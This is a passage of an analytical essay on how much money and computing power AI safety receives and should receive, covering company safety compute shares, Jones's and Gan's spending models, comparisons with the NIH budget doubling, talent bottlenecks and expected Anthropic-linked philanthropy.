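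The difference is partly due to who controlled the money. The agencies controlled the whole budget and could set aside part of it before giving the rest to the laboratories. OpenAI's safety team had to ask its own company for chips that other teams also wanted.

| Case | Share | Share of what | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and others, 2024 | at least 33% | AI research and development budgets, for safety and ethical use | A proposal |
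| OpenAI, 2023 | 20% | Computing power secured by July 2023, spread over four years | Not delivered, according to *Fortune* |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | about 6% | Computing power for AI research in one week, for safety narrowly defined | Reported by the company |
| Human Genome Project, 1990–2003 | 3% to 5% | The US agencies' genome budgets, for ethical, legal and social questions | Set aside each year |

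The genome figure is a weak precedent for AI safety, although people sometimes cite it as one. The money paid scholars to study the consequences of a technology, and none of it went toward making the technology itself less dangerous. The figure is a better benchmark for AI governance and ethics, which have no comparable set-aside. The funding was large as field building because it gave bioethics a steady source of public money after the big foundations had moved on.

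### When the share rises and the work does not

Safety's share of a budget can rise because the rest of the budget shrinks. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) illustrates a slowdown with two imaginary companies. Capabilities research uses 66% of all computing power at the first, which has made no effort to slow down, and 20% at the second. If both gave safety 5% of their computing power, safety would make up 7% of research computing at the first company (5 out of 71) and 20% at the second (5 out of 25), although the amount of safety work would be the same.

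Whether that counts as an improvement depends on why one cares about the share. The second company has done no additional safety research, so it is no better if the concern is a shortage of research. But slowing capability work may help in itself. In Gan's model, slowing down gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, though it also prolongs exposure to the models already in use.

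A company can also halve its safety share and still double its safety computing if its research computing grows fourfold in a year. Gan points out that when total computing power doubles every six months, a constant 5% share of it doubles too. A company that publishes only the percentage hides these changes in the amount, so it should publish both.

Relabelling work as safety research is hard to detect. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and more useful, so a company can classify that work either way. Suppose 6% of research computing goes to work that serves only safety and 10% to work that serves both aims. The company can honestly report 6% or 16%, and switching from the lower figure to the higher one would make its safety effort appear to nearly triple. Anthropic's rule for mixed work gives the lower, more cautious figure, but another company with a looser rule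 could appear to do more.

Dean and Larsen propose a way to check how companies use their chips. Each company would log every job, including its hours, who ran it and which model it involved, and then classify it as capabilities work or something else. They argue that the basic version is too easy to cheat for verifying a slowdown, but that extra safeguards could reduce the error to about 6%. That might be accurate enough to show whether a company has cut its capabilities work from 66% to 20%. It would be too imprecise to check a safety share of 6%, because the error would be as large as the share itself.

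A company can partly address this problem by reporting mixed work as a separate category and keeping the same rule from year to year, and outsiders can check samples of the classification. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems and data so that they can monitor these measurements. Until they do, its 6% figure is self-reported, though a company trying to impress would probably have reported a higher one.

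### Dividing by harm

The denominators so far are all amounts of money or computing power, but a field's funding can also be divided by the harm it is supposed to prevent. This ratio is closer to what people mean when they call a problem neglected, and medical researchers have tried it.

*The Relation between Funding by the National Institutes of Health and the Burden of Disease* (Gross, Anderson and Powe, *New England Journal of Medicine*, 1999) compared the agency's 1996 spending on 29 diseases and conditions with six measures of the burden each placed on Americans. It used the correlation coefficient, r, which is 0 when there is no linear relation and 1 when there is a perfect positive one.

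| Measure of burden | Relation to funding |
|---|---|
| New cases | None detected |
| Existing cases | None detected |
| Days in hospital | None detected |
| Deaths | Weak (r = 0.40) |
| Years of life lost | Weak (r = 0.42) |
| Disability-adjusted life-years, which combine early death with years of ill health | Fairly strong (r = 0.62) |

The agency appears to have ignored disease burden if burden is measured by the number of cases, but to have paid it a good deal of attention if burden is measured in disability-adjusted life-years. Even disability-adjusted life-years accounted for only 38% of the variation in funding (the square of the 0.62 correlation).

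Some conclusions about individual diseases also changed with the measure, but others didn't. AIDS, breast cancer, diabetes and dementia received relatively generous funding whether the authors used deaths, years of life lost or disability-adjusted life-years. Peptic ulcers and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lung condition) received relatively little. A conclusion that holds under several measures deserves more trust than one that depends on a single measure.

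These researchers disagreed with nobody about whether people were dying of lung disease. For AI, most of the harm that worries safety researchers lies in the future, so the burden has to be an expected one, meaning the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose the harm is the death of all 8 billion people and the probability is spread evenly over a century. AI safety's funding per expected death is then:

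$500 million ÷ (probability × 8 billion ÷ 100)

Neglected-disease research offers a rough standard. HIV, tuberculosis and malaria kill about 2.5 million people a year, so the $4.17 billion that funders spent in 2023 was at most about $1,700 per death. (Counting deaths from the other diseases it covers would lower the figure.)

| Chance that AI kills everyone this century | Expected deaths a year | AI safety funding per expected death | Compared with neglected diseases |
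|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 million | $125 | about 13 times less |
| 0.4% | 320,000 | about $1,600 | about the same |
| 0.01% | 8,000 | $62,500 | about 37 times more |

The 5% is not an extreme assumption. Globaia reports that the median AI researcher's estimate rose from 5% to 10% between two surveys, although those estimates include a permanent loss of human control as well as extinction. Sceptics would choose 0.01% or less. The calculation leaves out the smaller harms that AI already causes. It also leaves out future generations, and counting them would make the burden much larger.

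The choice of probability changes the result by a factor of 500, while the choice between deaths and disability-adjusted life-years in the 1999 study changed a correlation from 0.40 to 0.62. Better data can narrow a disagreement about lung disease, because hospitals and registrars record cases and deaths every year. There are no such records for a catastrophe that has never happened, so two people who agree on how much money AI safety receives can still reach opposite conclusions if their probability estimates fall on either side of 0.4%.

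## Estimating how much would be enough

Funding per expected death shows how neglected a problem is, but not how much money it should get, which also depends on how much harm the money would prevent. There is no agreed list of the work that AI safety needs, so economists start from the size of the possible loss and ask how much it would be worth paying to reduce it.

Companies can budget for computer security in the same way. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes Gordon and Loeb's 2002 rule that, under broad assumptions, a company should never spend more than about 37% of the loss it expects from a breach, because the last weaknesses cost the most to fix. A $50 million breach with a 20% chance of happening has an expected loss of $10 million, so the company should spend at most $3.7 million.

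### Jones's model

The best-known estimate of this kind for AI comes from *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025). It starts from the roughly $10 million at which American regulators value a life, a figure that reflects what people will pay to avoid small risks. For example, if 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average (Platypus Economics). Airbags cost Americans about $6 billion a year and save about 5,000 lives, or $1.2 million per life, which is well below $10 million.

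Jones supposes that people give up some consumption to lower a one-off risk that AI kills everyone. They should keep spending until another dollar of safety is worth no more to them than the dollar of consumption it replaces. If *s* is the share of GDP they spend, that happens when:

*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones takes 0.01, so 1% more spending lowers the risk by 0.01% of itself. The risk is 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, and $10 million is about 180 times the $56,000 that an average American consumes in a year. This gives:

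0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

Jones treats all three inputs as cautious, so 1.8% of GDP is meant as a minimum.

For a fuller estimate, Jones specifies how the risk responds to any level of spending. In the baseline, the 1% risk arrives after ten years, and no amount of money can remove half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would halve the other half. If the country spends a share *s* of its GDP every year for ten years, then:

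remaining risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^(10*s*)

Spending 10% of GDP a year, for instance, leaves a risk of 0.75%. Jones finds that the best level is 15.8% a year, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. The table shows how the best level changes when one assumption changes.

| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP a year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
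| The risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk, not half | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes four fifths of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |

The best amount to spend falls if spending is less effective, because the money buys too little risk reduction, and also if it is more effective, because the country can get most of the reduction for less. If effectiveness is a fifth of the baseline, or the risk is only 0.1%, the best amount is zero.

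Jones then ran 10 million simulations with random values, including risks between 0% and 2%. The answer averaged 8.1% of GDP, and was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones put the minimum at 1% of American GDP, more than $310 billion a year. Jones has since taken leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic, according to Platypus Economics, but wrote the paper before the move.

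### What ten years of spending costs

The baseline answer costs more than it is worth at Jones's own value of life. Spending 15.8% a year for ten years costs the average American about $88,000, even if the percentage is taken from consumption of $56,000 a year instead of the higher figure for GDP. In return, that person's risk of death falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million a life. The spending also exceeds Gordon and Loeb's limit, which is $37,000 for an expected loss of $100,000 (1% of $10 million).

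The cause seems to be a mismatch of time units in the March 2025 draft. Jones measures the value of a life in years of consumption, but the model treats the ten years in which people pay as a single year. It therefore counts ten years of results against one year of cost.

Correcting this has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. Jones's 15.8% is then the right answer for a risk of 10%, and the 8.3% is right for a risk of 5%. For the baseline risk of 1%, the right answer is zero, because even the first dollars spent would save American lives at about $16 million each, above the limit of about $10 million that regulators use.

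The case for very heavy spending therefore depends on the probability more than Jones's table suggests. Most of Jones's conclusion holds at the median AI researcher's estimate of 5% to 10%, but not at 1%, at least under this model's other assumptions.

The shorter calculation still holds, but it gives a smaller result once its 1.8% is treated as a total for the ten years. That is about $1,000 a person, or $100 a year. For 340 million Americans it comes to $34 billion a year, 68 times what philanthropists worldwide committed to AI safety in 2025. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* concluded that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much as the world spent in 2024, but it used Jones's uncorrected range and too low a figure for current spending.

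### Diminishing returns

With the same 1% risk, one calculation gives $34 billion a year and the other gives zero, because they make different assumptions about how much the first dollars achieve.

The usual assumption about research is that each doubling of spending buys the same gain. Suppose that each doubling lowers the chance of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points. A field that spends $100 million a year needs another $100 million to get that gain, and a field that spends $1.6 billion needs another $1.6 billion. The value of an extra dollar is then inversely proportional to the size of the field:

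gain from an extra dollar ∝ 1 ÷ current spending

Philanthropic commitments to AI safety are expected to grow from about $500 million in 2025 to $1.8 billion in 2026. By this rule, an extra dollar in 2026 would buy a little over a quarter of what it bought in 2025.

Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, called this pattern the law of logarithmic returns. The explanation is that researchers take the cheapest and best opportunities first. One piece of evidence is that the number of new drugs approved in the United States has grown roughly linearly while spending on drug research has grown exponentially. The rule is least reliable for very young fields, where returns may be higher. Cotton-Barratt cites Roland Wagner-Döbler's finding that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the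 square root in new ones. If returns in AI safety follow a square root, an extra dollar in 2026 would still buy just over half of what it bought in 2025.

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* uses the same idea in its ratings, defining a problem's solvability as the fraction of it that doubling the effort would solve. It also says returns might rise with spending at very small scales.

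Some problems clearly don't have diminishing returns at every level of spending. Doubling spending on a Covid vaccine from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing directly, because neither sum could pay for making and distributing billions of doses, but doubling a budget of $100 billion would have achieved a great deal. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, a forum post, argues that diminishing returns may be less common than people assume, and that even where returns do diminish, an extra dollar doesn't always do more good in the less crowded cause.

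In Jones's shorter calculation, risk falls almost logarithmically with spending. Each doubling removes about 0.7% of the risk, so the first few billion dollars do far more per dollar than later spending. In the fuller model, an extra dollar keeps at least half of its initial value until spending reaches 10% of GDP a year, so the field's being tiny adds almost nothing to the value of an extra dollar. The shorter calculation is the better choice if AI safety still has important problems that are cheap to solve, and the fuller model is better if progress will take enormous projects.

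### Counting other people

Jones's baseline assumes that Americans pay only to protect their own lives, but a lower risk of extinction protects all 8 billion people. In the corrected baseline, the first spending would save American lives at a cost of $16 million each, or only about $700,000 per life if every country's people count. Americans who valued a foreigner's life at just 3% of an American's would have reason to start spending.

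An extension of Jones's model divides income between people's own consumption, foreign aid and AI safety. It uses the share of GDP that a country spends on life-saving aid to estimate how much the country values strangers' lives, then applies the same value to the lives that AI safety might save. This raises the best level of safety spending from 1.8% of GDP to about 4%. If both figures need the same correction for ten years of payments, they become about 0.2% and 0.4%.

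Counting future generations has a larger effect. When Jones counted as many future people as there are people alive today, the baseline estimate rose from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. With all ten years of payments counted, the same change raises the estimate from zero to about 5%.

Shulman and Thornley advise governments not to justify catastrophe prevention by appealing to the interests of future generations. They point out that giving enough weight to future people would justify reducing the risk of catastrophe even if it required extreme sacrifices from people alive now, and they argue that a democratic government can't base its policy on that. In their view, ordinary cost-benefit analysis already shows that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

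### Gan's model of computing power

Gan asks how an AI company should divide its chips between capability research, safety research and customers. The model covers 18 months in which AI goes from automating the work of programmers to outperforming the top human experts. Computing power doubles every six months, and at "full speed" the company gives 50% of it to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers.

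The danger is a permanent loss of human control. Each month carries some hazard, and adding the hazard over the whole period gives a total, *H*. The probability of catastrophe is then:

*P* = 1 − e^(−*H*)

At full speed *H* is 1.39, so the probability is 75%. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later hazard, so early work protects more than late work. Half of this learning needs no dedicated chips, because a company learns something just from watching its models in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share:

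speed of learning = ½ + ½ × √(safety's share ÷ 5%)

Almost tripling the share, from 5% to 14.8%, therefore speeds up learning by only 36%.

A regulator in the model wants to minimise the risk without depriving customers of too many services. In the main case, customers can lose up to 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. Giving safety a constant 14.8% of the chips reaches that limit and lowers the probability of catastrophe to 58%. Giving safety more than a third of the chips at the start, then returning to 5% by the time capability is halfway to its endpoint, lowers the probability to 51% for the same loss of services.

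Gan also reports a version in which the front-loaded plan lowers the probability from 25% at full speed to 14%. The plan reduces *H* by 49% in both versions, so the regulator gets the same proportional benefit whether the starting danger is high or low.

Larger sacrifices buy less and less, especially if they come only from customers.

| Customer services given up | Probability of catastrophe if only customers pay | Probability if the company can also slow capability research |
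|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| 11.5% | 51% | 51% |
| 34.5% | 36% | 34% |
| 69.1% | 30% | 21% |

The last column assumes that all the chips no longer needed for capability research can serve customers once the period ends. Under that assumption, slowing research delays those added services, so it is worth doing only when the regulator will accept a large loss of services. If those chips couldn't serve customers, slowing research would help even at the smallest budget, and the probability would fall to 50% instead of 51%.

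These percentages come from other people's judgements and Gan's own assumptions. The 75% and the 18 months are from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the probability from 75% to 40%. The 40% is also the AI Futures Project's figure, but the group gave it for a regime of strict safety requirements, which Gan chose to treat as a 12-month pause. The 50/5/45 split is also an assumption, though its 5% for safety equals 9% of research computing, not far above the 6% that Anthropic reported.

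The most important assumption is that the danger ends when AI reaches the top-expert level, perhaps because a system still under control can help align its successors. In one test where the danger continues past that level, a constant plan with the same 11.5% allowance leaves a 99% probability of catastrophe.

Gan's model can rank ways of using a given sacrifice, but it can't determine how large the sacrifice should be, because the regulator's allowance is set outside the model. Few people would consider a probability of 51%, or even 14%, safe enough.

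### Objections to the estimates

**Nobody has measured how effective the spending is.** In slides from July 2025, Jones reached the same 1.8% with an effectiveness of 0.1, which is ten times higher, and a risk of 0.1%, which is ten times lower. The slides list the evidence on effectiveness as an open question. Some of the spending might even increase the risk, which neither Jones nor Gan allows for. People who work on AI risk often accuse each other of making it worse.

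Gan partly answers this by testing 13 versions of how safety research might work. In the ten where safety work doesn't also make AI more capable, a plan chosen in advance did almost as well as one chosen with full knowledge, within 0.15 percentage points at the 11.5% allowance. In those cases, a regulator could choose a sensible split without knowing exactly how productive safety research is. The gap was much larger in the three versions where safety work does make AI more capable. The results also don't show how large the budget should be.

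**Global health may save lives for far less.** A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* pointed out that GiveWell, a charity evaluator, recommends charities that save a life for about $5,000, or 1/2,000 of the $10 million in Jones's model. The poster replied that Jones was addressing policymakers, who use the $10 million figure and count only their own citizens.

The comparison also mixes what a government would pay for a life with what saving one costs. Jones's shorter calculation gives a cost that can be compared with the charities'. If funders keep spending $500 million a year for ten years, another 1%, or $50 million, would lower a 1% risk by one in a million, saving 8,000 of 8 billion lives on average. That is $6,250 a life, close to the charities' $5,000. At $34 billion a year, diminishing returns raise the cost to about $425,000 a life. A donor who cares equally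 about everyone alive today could reasonably support AI safety at its present size, but should switch to global health long before the field reaches $34 billion a year. Counting future generations would justify much more spending on AI safety before that switch.

**Governments don't pay this much to prevent extinction.** *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier 2025), a published response to Jones, compares AI with asteroids. A generous estimate of American spending on asteroid defence is $3 billion. Chevalier guesses that this spending has halved the risk of a devastating strike, which would save about 4,000 American lives on average over ten years. On these figures, the United States has paid around $750,000 per life, a tenth of the value that Jones uses for people ten years from now.

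Chevalier suggests that people may not see extinction as the sum of billions of individual deaths, or may not understand very small probabilities. Countries can also leave the cost to others, since deflecting an asteroid protects everyone. They could do the same with AI safety, and a country could even profit by racing ahead while others paid for it. At the asteroid rate, Jones's $34 billion a year would fall to $3.4 billion, which is still about seven times what philanthropists committed in 2025. But that rate reflects how governments behave, and Jones was asking what they should do.

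**A high willingness to pay doesn't mean there are enough projects to fund.** Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, estimate that society should give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid extinction by AI, even at risks near the bottom of experts' estimates. Their calculation assumes that the payment makes a prosperous future certain, but no one can buy that certainty. According to *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026), Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant is $160 million for Resolution. Spending $34 billion a year would require more than 200 projects of that size every year, and the field couldn't absorb anything like that soon.

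Part of the reply is that "spending" in these models need not mean grants. Most of the 4% of GDP that Jones says the United States spent on Covid was economic activity that people gave up by staying at home. A government could likewise reduce the risk by making companies delay a model, and the cost would be the income and services people lost in the meantime. Gan counts the cost the same way. The objection is much stronger against using Jones's numbers as a target for donors than against using them to judge a regulation.

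### The missing share for field building

Jones and Gan both estimate how much in total should go to reducing risk, but neither says how much of it should go to training people or founding organisations. Jones's total could pay for researchers, chips, inspections or delay. Gan's model includes computing power but not researchers.

Estimating a field-building budget from a total requires further assumptions about staff. If half of the $34 billion a year paid for people at $500,000 each, it would employ 34,000 people, compared with about 1,000 in the core field now. At the 2025 cost of $550,000 to $1.1 million for each person added, recruiting them would cost $19 billion to $37 billion, or 5% to 11% of the ten-year total. If only a tenth of the money paid for people, field building would need 1% to 2% of the total. Philanthropists gave field building a larger share of their AI safety money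 in 2025, 30% to 43%, but that isn't necessarily excessive, since a field has to recruit people before it can employ them.

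## How fast a field can grow

At 25% a year, a core field of 1,000 people would need almost 16 years to reach the 34,000 that $34 billion a year might employ. Growth rates are therefore worth comparing across fields, as well as sizes.

### Doubling times

A field that grows by the same percentage every year doubles at regular intervals:

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + growth rate)

McAleese estimated that technical staff grew by 21% a year and non-technical staff by 30%, on the doubtful assumption that no organisation had changed size since it opened. A field doubles in 3.6 years at 21% and in 2.6 years at 30%. Growing from 1,100 people to 10,000 would take about 12 years at 21%, ten at 25% and eight at 30%.

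A constant growth rate gets harder to sustain each year because the field has to add more people. At 25% a year, a field of 1,100 people adds 275, but a field of 8,000 has to add 2,000. If a tenth of the larger field's staff leave every year, it has to hire 2,800.

| Case | Change | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| American environmental lobbyists, 1969–1975 | 2 to 40 | 65% | 1.4 years |
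| Apollo contractors' staff, 1960–1965 | 36,500 to 376,700 | 59% | 1.5 years |
| AI safety, non-technical staff | McAleese's estimate | 30% | 2.6 years |
| AI safety, technical staff | McAleese's estimate | 21% | 3.6 years |
| Budget of the US National Institutes of Health, 1998–2003 | $14 billion to $27 billion | 14% | 5.3 years |
| Certified American geriatricians, 1992–1996 | 6,789 to 11,184 | 13% | 5.6 years |

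A field can grow by a high percentage most easily from a small base, as the example of the two lobbyists shows. Apollo started large and still grew by 59% a year, but it hired engineers whom universities and aircraft companies had already trained, and its staff was shrinking before the first Moon landing. The number of geriatricians also fell after 1996.

Money for AI safety has grown much faster than its staff. Philanthropic commitments are set to rise about 3.6-fold between 2025 and 2026. If staff grew by 25% over the same period, commitments per person would nearly triple. Some of that money is for later years, but few fields have had to take in so much so quickly.

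### When the NIH budget doubled

The best-documented case of rapid growth is the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of basic biological research in the United States. Congress raised it from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003, then almost froze it. Adjusted for the rising cost of biomedical research, the increase was 66%, according to *Be Careful What You Wish For* in Issues in Science and Technology.

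The number of researchers rose much less. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What if Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, report that the number of postdocs (researchers with a doctorate who work in someone else's laboratory) in the biological sciences grew by 18%. The number of senior life-science faculty grew by 13%. Many of the additional postdocs came from abroad.

Much of the money went into larger grants. The R01 is the standard NIH grant to a scientist with a laboratory. Between 1997 and 2003, the number of R01s for new projects rose by 30%, and their average value rose by 59%, from about $217,000 to $345,000. Spending on these grants doubled as a result, and the larger awards account for nearly two thirds of the increase.

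Adding new and continuing R01s together shows what happened to applicants.

| | 1997 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 20,324 | 24,523 | 28,980 |
| Grants awarded | 6,100 | 7,384 | 6,000 |
| Success rate | 30% | 30% | 21% |

Three years after the growth stopped, the NIH was awarding fewer of these grants than before the doubling. Applications kept rising because scientists who feared losing their laboratories applied repeatedly. The share of new proposals that won a grant at the first attempt fell from 17% in 2003 to 7.9% in 2006.

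Universities had also committed themselves to growth. The Finch and Pea's *The state of R01 funding and how we got here* (2012) describes how they borrowed to expand and hired scientists whose salaries depended on winning grants. Adjusted for general inflation, the NIH budget was 6.6% smaller in 2007 than in 2004.

Much of the harm fell on young scientists, though the grant figures alone don't show it. Between 2003 and 2006 the success rate of first-time applicants fell from 20.5% to 14.7%, and that of experienced applicants fell slightly more in proportion, from 35.1% to 23.6%. Postdocs, who rarely applied for R01s, were in the worst position. In the 1970s about three quarters of postdocs found academic jobs, but Freeman and Van Reenen expected no more than 20% to 30% of the larger group in the 2000s to do so.

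The average age at which scientists won their first R01 was already rising before the NIH budget doubled, and it went from 35 in 1970 to 43 in 2005. The extra money did not reverse this trend. Ten years after the doubling ended, the share of laboratories headed by young scientists had fallen to nearly half its 1998 level, according to Pacific Standard's *How We’re Unintentionally Defunding the National Institutes of Health*.

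It is hard to tell how much science the money bought. The number of American biomedical papers grew steadily after 1999 but did not accelerate. Freeman and Van Reenen also cite a comparison of scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant between 1980 and 2000 with those who narrowly missed one. Winning raised output only slightly, though more for younger scientists. The money may have made the papers better, and nobody can observe what a slower increase in funding would have produced.

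### Why a surge costs more than steady growth

Freeman and Van Reenen explain the aftermath with a model that economists use for investment in factories:

researchers this year = newcomers + (1 − share who leave) × researchers last year

Suppose a field of 1,000 people loses 10% of them a year and doubles to 2,000. If it grows by 500 a year for two years, it needs 600 newcomers in the first year and 650 in the second. After that it needs only 200 a year to replace those who leave, so more than two thirds of the places for newcomers disappear. If it grows by 100 a year for ten years instead, it needs between 200 and 290 newcomers each year and 200 a year afterwards, a steadier number that training programmes can plan for.

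The model also assumes that disruption rises faster than the pace of growth, so opening five laboratories at once is more than five times as disruptive as opening one. If disruption rises with the square of the number of people added each year, growing by 500 a year for two years causes five times as much disruption as growing by 100 a year for ten.

### Who is in short supply

A field that trains its own people can grow only as fast as its experienced members can teach:

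maximum growth = share who can mentor × newcomers per mentor − share who leave

Suppose 200 people in a field of 1,000 can each mentor two newcomers a year, and a tenth of the field leaves each year. The field can grow by at most 30% in the first year. If none of the newcomers can mentor yet, only 180 mentors remain among 1,300 people the next year, and maximum growth falls to 18%.

AI safety seems to be near a limit of this kind. Many of its research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet 2,000 to 2,500 fellows are likely to finish in 2026. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. If the same share of 2,000 fellows did so, 1,600 people would join the field in one year, more than McAleese counted in the whole field. The comparison is imperfect because some people complete several fellowships and some join company teams outside McAleese's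 count. Other programmes also probably place a smaller share than MATS, and some fellows may end up like the postdocs of 2006.

Employers have plenty of junior applicants but too few senior researchers to supervise them, so they hire people who can already work alone. Research managers are especially hard to find. Advances in AI are pushing demand further towards experienced staff, which may leave even fewer openings for beginners.

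Policy work has fewer training routes, perhaps 15 to 20 fellowships. At least a few have left places empty, possibly because too few applicants met their standard. Many of the jobs are in Washington or Brussels, and some require a particular citizenship or a security clearance.

Organisations also struggle to hire senior operations staff, who handle recruitment, contracts and finance. Candidates tend to be either committed to the subject but junior, or experienced but new to it. A group without a good head of operations may be unable to take on more researchers, however much money it has.

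Grantmakers are scarce too. Only 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants, according to a rough estimate from March 2026. That is $8 million to $17 million per grantmaker for the $500 million committed in 2025, and $30 million to $60 million for the $1.8 billion expected in 2026. Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient's technical safety team tripled, but funding grew faster.

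Former and current Coefficient staff report that good proposals have waited or failed because nobody had time to review them. Favaloro, who made technical safety grants there, agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held back its giving. But when the team looked for projects it had missed, it found surprisingly few excellent ones that were ready for funding. More grantmakers would help most if they also persuaded people to start such projects.

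There is little hard evidence of a shortage of founders. Nobody publishes how many AI safety organisations open each year or how many survive, and no incubator (a programme that helps founders get started) has reported a lack of good candidates. A shortage of leaders could also go unnoticed, because a researcher may take over an organisation out of duty when nobody better suited applies.

Most public information about hiring comes from a few organisations, chiefly MATS and Coefficient. As of spring 2026, there was almost nothing recent about the needs of policy groups or other funders. The shortage of senior researchers is the best supported claim because hiring managers at several organisations describe it. The other evidence is mostly testimony from people who were recruiting.

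### Pledged, sellable and likely to arrive

Far more money may be coming. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, reached the estimate of $370 billion in philanthropic assets by adding up three holdings at the valuations of May 2026:

- the OpenAI Foundation's 26% of a company worth $850 billion, or about $220 billion;
- the shares that Anthropic's founders had pledged to give away, about $90 billion;
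- Anthropic employees' donations and the company's matching gifts, about $60 billion.

Spending 10% of the total each year would provide $37 billion for all causes. Ransohoff also reached nearly $100 billion a year by assuming that both companies doubled in value and donors spent 15%. Berger speaks of roughly $40 billion a year but warns that the range of possible outcomes is very wide.

*Voluntary, revocable* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the prospectus for Anthropic's November 2026 listing describes the founders' pledges, worth $112 billion at the listing price, as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The pledges are not legally binding.

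Anthropic's own contribution is firmer. It has put 847 million shares, 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund that it owns. Employees have pledged an estimated $23 billion in shares, which would bring about $53 billion in matching gifts. Excluding the founders' pledges, these commitments were worth $156 billion on the day of the listing and $144 billion four days later, because the share price had fallen.

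Most of these shares cannot be sold yet. Employees could sell 10% of theirs on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, they must schedule each sale weeks in advance. The founders may have to wait until November 2027 to sell all of their shares.

According to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, employees, directors and other holders, but not the founders, could sell up to 1.6 billion shares in the first 76 days. If the fund's 847 million shares are 5% of the company, 1.6 billion is less than a tenth of all shares.

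Money can also fail to reach charities after donors have given it away. Many employees are likely to use donor-advised funds, which give an immediate tax deduction and let donors choose charities later, with no deadline. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich said that the rich gave away only about 1% to 1.5% a year in earlier waves of new wealth. Berger replied that donor-advised funds pay out around 20% a year on average. Reich accepted 15% to 20% but said that the industry publishes no data on individual accounts, so some donors may leave their money in the funds for life.

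In May 2026, forecasters in Manifold's play-money market *How much Anthropic money will have been donated to charity?* thought total donations from Anthropic wealth by the end of 2030 would most likely be between $3 billion and $10 billion. The market had little trading and predates the listing, but that range is far below what Ransohoff's 10% rate implies.

AI safety's share is the least certain figure. UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports that TechCrunch's interviews suggest much of the employees' money will go to AI safety and groups linked to effective altruism. Other causes are competing for it. Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026) makes the case for global health, and Fortune (2026) reports that campaigners against factory farming have held dinners at AI companies. Anthropic's recent commitments include $200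 million for research on AI and jobs and $150 million for a fellowship that helps charities use AI.

The table applies two invented shares to three rates of giving.

| Donors' behaviour | All causes, a year | If AI safety gets 2% | If AI safety gets 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| They spend 1.5% of $370 billion | $5.6 billion | $110 million | $560 million |
| They spend 10% of $370 billion | $37 billion | $740 million | $3.7 billion |
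| Ransohoff's high case | about $100 billion | $2 billion | $10 billion |

The results differ by a factor of about 90. At the low end, the new money would add less than a tenth to the commitments expected for 2026. At $3.7 billion a year, if half went to employing people at $500,000 each, it would support 3,700 people. A field of 1,100 people growing at 25% a year would take more than five years to reach that size.

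### Growing too fast or too slowly

The argument for restraint is that when funding grows faster than the supply of experienced people, it raises salaries and grant sizes more than output. Organisations lower their hiring standards, mentors take on too many people, and newcomers train for jobs that disappear when the funding ends. The Finch and Pea's *All trace of the doubled NIH budget has vanished* (2013) suggests that doubling the NIH budget may have left medical research worse off than 15 years of moderate increases would have.

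AI safety could face the same kind of reversal, because much of its future funding depends on the share prices of a few AI companies. But the NIH was already a huge agency in 1998, and many of its postdocs were competing for a small number of permanent academic posts. AI safety researchers can also work for companies, governments and nonprofits, so a funding cut would not necessarily end as many careers.

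The argument for growing quickly is that if dangerous AI arrives within a few years, researchers who finish training afterwards will be of little use, and money saved for later may come too late to help. Reich made a related point that donors who believe AI will bring abundance within 10 or 20 years should logically spend most of their money before then. Freeman and Van Reenen themselves accept in Issues in Science and Technology that sharp increases are sometimes better than steady ones.

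For the field that grows from 1,000 to 2,000 people, the value of growing quickly depends heavily on the deadline. Over five years, the two-year surge yields 4,500 extra years of work and the ten-year expansion yields 1,500, so the surge comes out ahead if the people it adds are more than a third as productive as those who join gradually. Over 20 years, the totals are 19,500 and 15,500, and the people added in the surge must be about 80% as productive. Someone who expects dangerous AI in five years can therefore accept a much larger loss of productivity from rapid growth than someone who expects it in 20.

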